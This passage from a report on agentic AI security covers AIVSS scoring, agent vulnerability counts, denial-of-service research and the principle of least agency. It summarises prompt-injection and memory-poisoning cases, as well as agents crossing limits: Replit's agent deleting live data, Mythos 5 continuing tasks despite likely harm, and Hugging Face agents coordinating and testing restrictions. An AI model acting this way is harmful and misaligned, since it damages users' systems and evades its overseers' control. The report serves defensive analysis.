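That second result also shows a weakness, because a flaw with no technical severity would still score 6.3. All ten worked examples score high or critical. Seven are critical, compared with only three under CVSS. A company that scored its agents this way might find that nearly everything was urgent. The examples assume weak protection, but strong protection would only lower all ten to medium, between about 4.7 and 6.7.

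AIVSS does not solve the problem of rare failures either. It raises the score for unpredictable behaviour, so an agent that always obeys an attack can score lower on that feature than one that obeys occasionally. OWASP warns assessors not to average the scores or rely on small differences, and calls the lowest mitigation factor provisional. AIVSS is therefore more useful for deciding which of an agent's features to restrict than for measuring its risk.

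### Ordinary flaws in agent software

Agents also contain many conventional defects. Help Net Security reports that OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, of which 28 were coding agents. The five with the most security advisories, or public notices of flaws, were:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* notes that the number of advisories appears to depend on adoption and community activity as well as autonomy, so these counts don't rank the projects by danger. A popular project that many outside researchers examine will publish more notices than an obscure one. Frequent releases also make review harder, and seven of the tracked projects released updates at least daily.

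Controlled testing gives firmer evidence. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for denial-of-service flaws, which let an outsider make a system unavailable by using up its memory or disk space. Their tool, AgentDoS, first reads an agent's code to find operations that store data and to work out when, if ever, the agent releases that data. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should trigger those operations, and the tool keeps and refines the ones that consume the most resources.

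AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents. Fifteen have received CVE numbers. In one agent, built for tasks such as literature reviews, the developers limited each download and each session but never deleted the downloaded files, so repeated sessions could fill the disk.

The model does nothing wrong in this example, since it only downloads a file that someone asks it to download. The developers can fix the flaw by deleting old files and capping total storage, although Luo and colleagues point out that a strict cap could stop the agent from finishing a legitimate review. Under the definition of cognitive risk, this is a classic vulnerability, even though the attacker reaches it through a language model.

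In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked for another old type of defect, in which untrusted text reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check, as in SQL injection. They report that such flaws could let an attacker take over an agent remotely. Their tool, AgentFuzz, detected only 7.9% of the resource flaws in Luo's test set, which shows how much the number of known vulnerabilities depends on what researchers' tools are built to find.

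Academic work has paid less attention to flaws in the action layer, such as misused tools and weak sandboxes. Only four of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed covered such flaws, a share they consider a poor match for the real risks.

### The case for a new kind of vulnerability

In a classic attack, the attacker makes software do something its designers did not allow. The EchoLeak attack used Copilot's intended functions of searching, summarising and answering. Any sentence an agent reads can affect what it does next, and no known check separates harmful sentences from useful ones. The failure is also probabilistic, so a developer can never show that it has been eliminated.

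*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers and classes about half of the attacks as specific to agents. Roughly another two in five either carry over unchanged from language models or become worse when a model gains tools and memory. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may therefore comply when it runs as part of an agent.

The Hugging Face incident best supports the view that these failures differ from classic software vulnerabilities. Hundreds of agents developed shared goals and recruited one another, although nobody had programmed those goals or planted a false instruction. Nobody could have predicted this behavior from a list of faulty components.

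The claim of novelty is convincing for an agent's decision to obey an instruction or cross a limit, but much else that goes wrong in a system containing an agent is less novel. An attack can be specific to agents and still rely on an old mistake. Cline's release, for example, depended on a shared cache and a token that its staff had failed to revoke. AgentDoS's vulnerabilities require no error of judgement. The survey's proportions count attacks in papers and don't measure damage in practice.

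### The case for familiar failures

In 1988, Hardy described a program that misused its authority on someone else's behalf. Security engineers already know to check input, separate duties and grant only the access a task requires, and these measures would have prevented much of the harm in the cases. Copilot could not have leaked documents without a way to load outside images, and Replit's agent could not have deleted live records without access to them. The 36 flaws that AgentDoS found are further evidence that developers are repeating old mistakes.

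NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database runs the query correctly and the fault lies in the application that passed on untrusted text. An application that gives a model's output too much power makes a similar mistake. On this view, developers can act now without waiting for models that handle every request correctly.

Prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can, because ordinary language has no equivalent of a parameterised query. CaMeL comes closest to providing one, but a false fact can still lead an agent to take an action that is permitted but wrong.

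Privilege also explains little when the agent needs the permission it misuses. A security-testing agent has to be able to attack systems, and GTG-1002's operators lied to Claude about whose systems it was attacking. A billing agent that pays a fraudulent supplier uses the authority its company gave it. In these cases, better permissions can limit the loss but cannot ensure that the agent makes the right decision.

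The number of advisories cannot settle the dispute in favour of familiar failures either, because advisories and CVE records mostly cover defects that a supplier can name and correct. If behavioural problems rarely receive a record, as Zafran says, these sources will mostly list ordinary flaws even if agents often make bad decisions.

### The case for the model's own dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as Mythos 5's tendency to continue a task despite likely harm. The best argument for focusing on dispositions comes from comparing models. In the replays of the GitHub attack, the other models were given the same history as Mythos 5, so its much higher attack rate must come largely from the model itself.

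Limits on access also depend on people predicting every route to harm. An agent trying hard to pass a test will look for routes they missed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found several. A model that gave enough weight to other people's interests would have stopped before testing the next limit. This argument gets stronger as agents become more capable, because they will find more of the gaps in any set of restrictions.

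This explanation fits the Mythos 5 and Hugging Face cases well. It may also fit Replit, but Lemkin's posts don't show whether the agent disregarded the freeze or lost track of it. It explains much less about EchoLeak or Gemini's memory, where a model tried to help and mistook a stranger's text for a request from its user. A well-intentioned model can also believe a forged log, as the IT-operations agents did when they proposed harmful repairs to try to restore the service.

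The ordinary flaws are also a problem for this position. If an agent's software never deletes its downloads, even a conscientious model will fill the disk when enough people ask it for files. The cases therefore have no single central problem. Dispositions matter most when an agent recognises a limit and crosses it, but input handling and privilege matter most when the agent had no chance to recognise one.

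### Least agency

OWASP introduced the principle of least agency in its list of security risks for AI agents. According to the security company Aikido, it means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The older rule of least privilege limits which files, accounts and systems a program can use. Least agency also limits what the agent may decide, including how many steps it takes, what it remembers and which actions it can complete without a person.

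On the AIVSS rating scale, an agent scores 0 for autonomy if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work, and 1 if it acts alone on live or critical systems. Two agents with the same database password could therefore differ in autonomy if only one needs approval before every change.

Least agency would have limited several of the cases without improving the agent's reasoning:

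- Cline's agent could have read a hostile title and chosen the wrong label, but without a shell it could not have installed a package.
- Replit's agent could have misjudged the freeze and deleted only development data.
- An assistant that forgets everything at the end of a session could have believed a false fact about a user on Monday without acting on it on Friday.
- An agent with a short time limit and a way to report an impossible task would have had fewer opportunities to attack someone else's systems.

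OWASP gave the underlying problem more prominence in September 2026. "Excessive Agency" ranks third in its new top ten risks for applications that use language models, according to a statement by Michael Bargury published with the list (OWASP, 2026). Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says that expert judgement and records of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk. OWASP's Steve Wilson says developers should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and enforce controls on what it can access, decide and do.

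The principle leaves people to judge how much autonomy a task requires, and they have commercial reasons to allow more than that. An agent that can fix a bug overnight is worth more than one that waits until morning for approval. People may also stop reading approval requests if the restrictions produce too many, as the study of 1,053 testers suggests. Software can enforce restrictions without asking anyone, which avoids this problem, but developers have to choose those restrictions before they know every task the agent will face.

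Least agency also doesn't protect against an operator who intends harm. GTG-1002 chose Claude's tools and targets, so only limits that Anthropic controlled could have helped. Even with an honest operator, an agent with very little autonomy may do damage. For example, a false bug report can cause an agent that only suggests priorities to mark a serious security hole as minor. An engineer who trusts the label may then leave the hole open for weeks.
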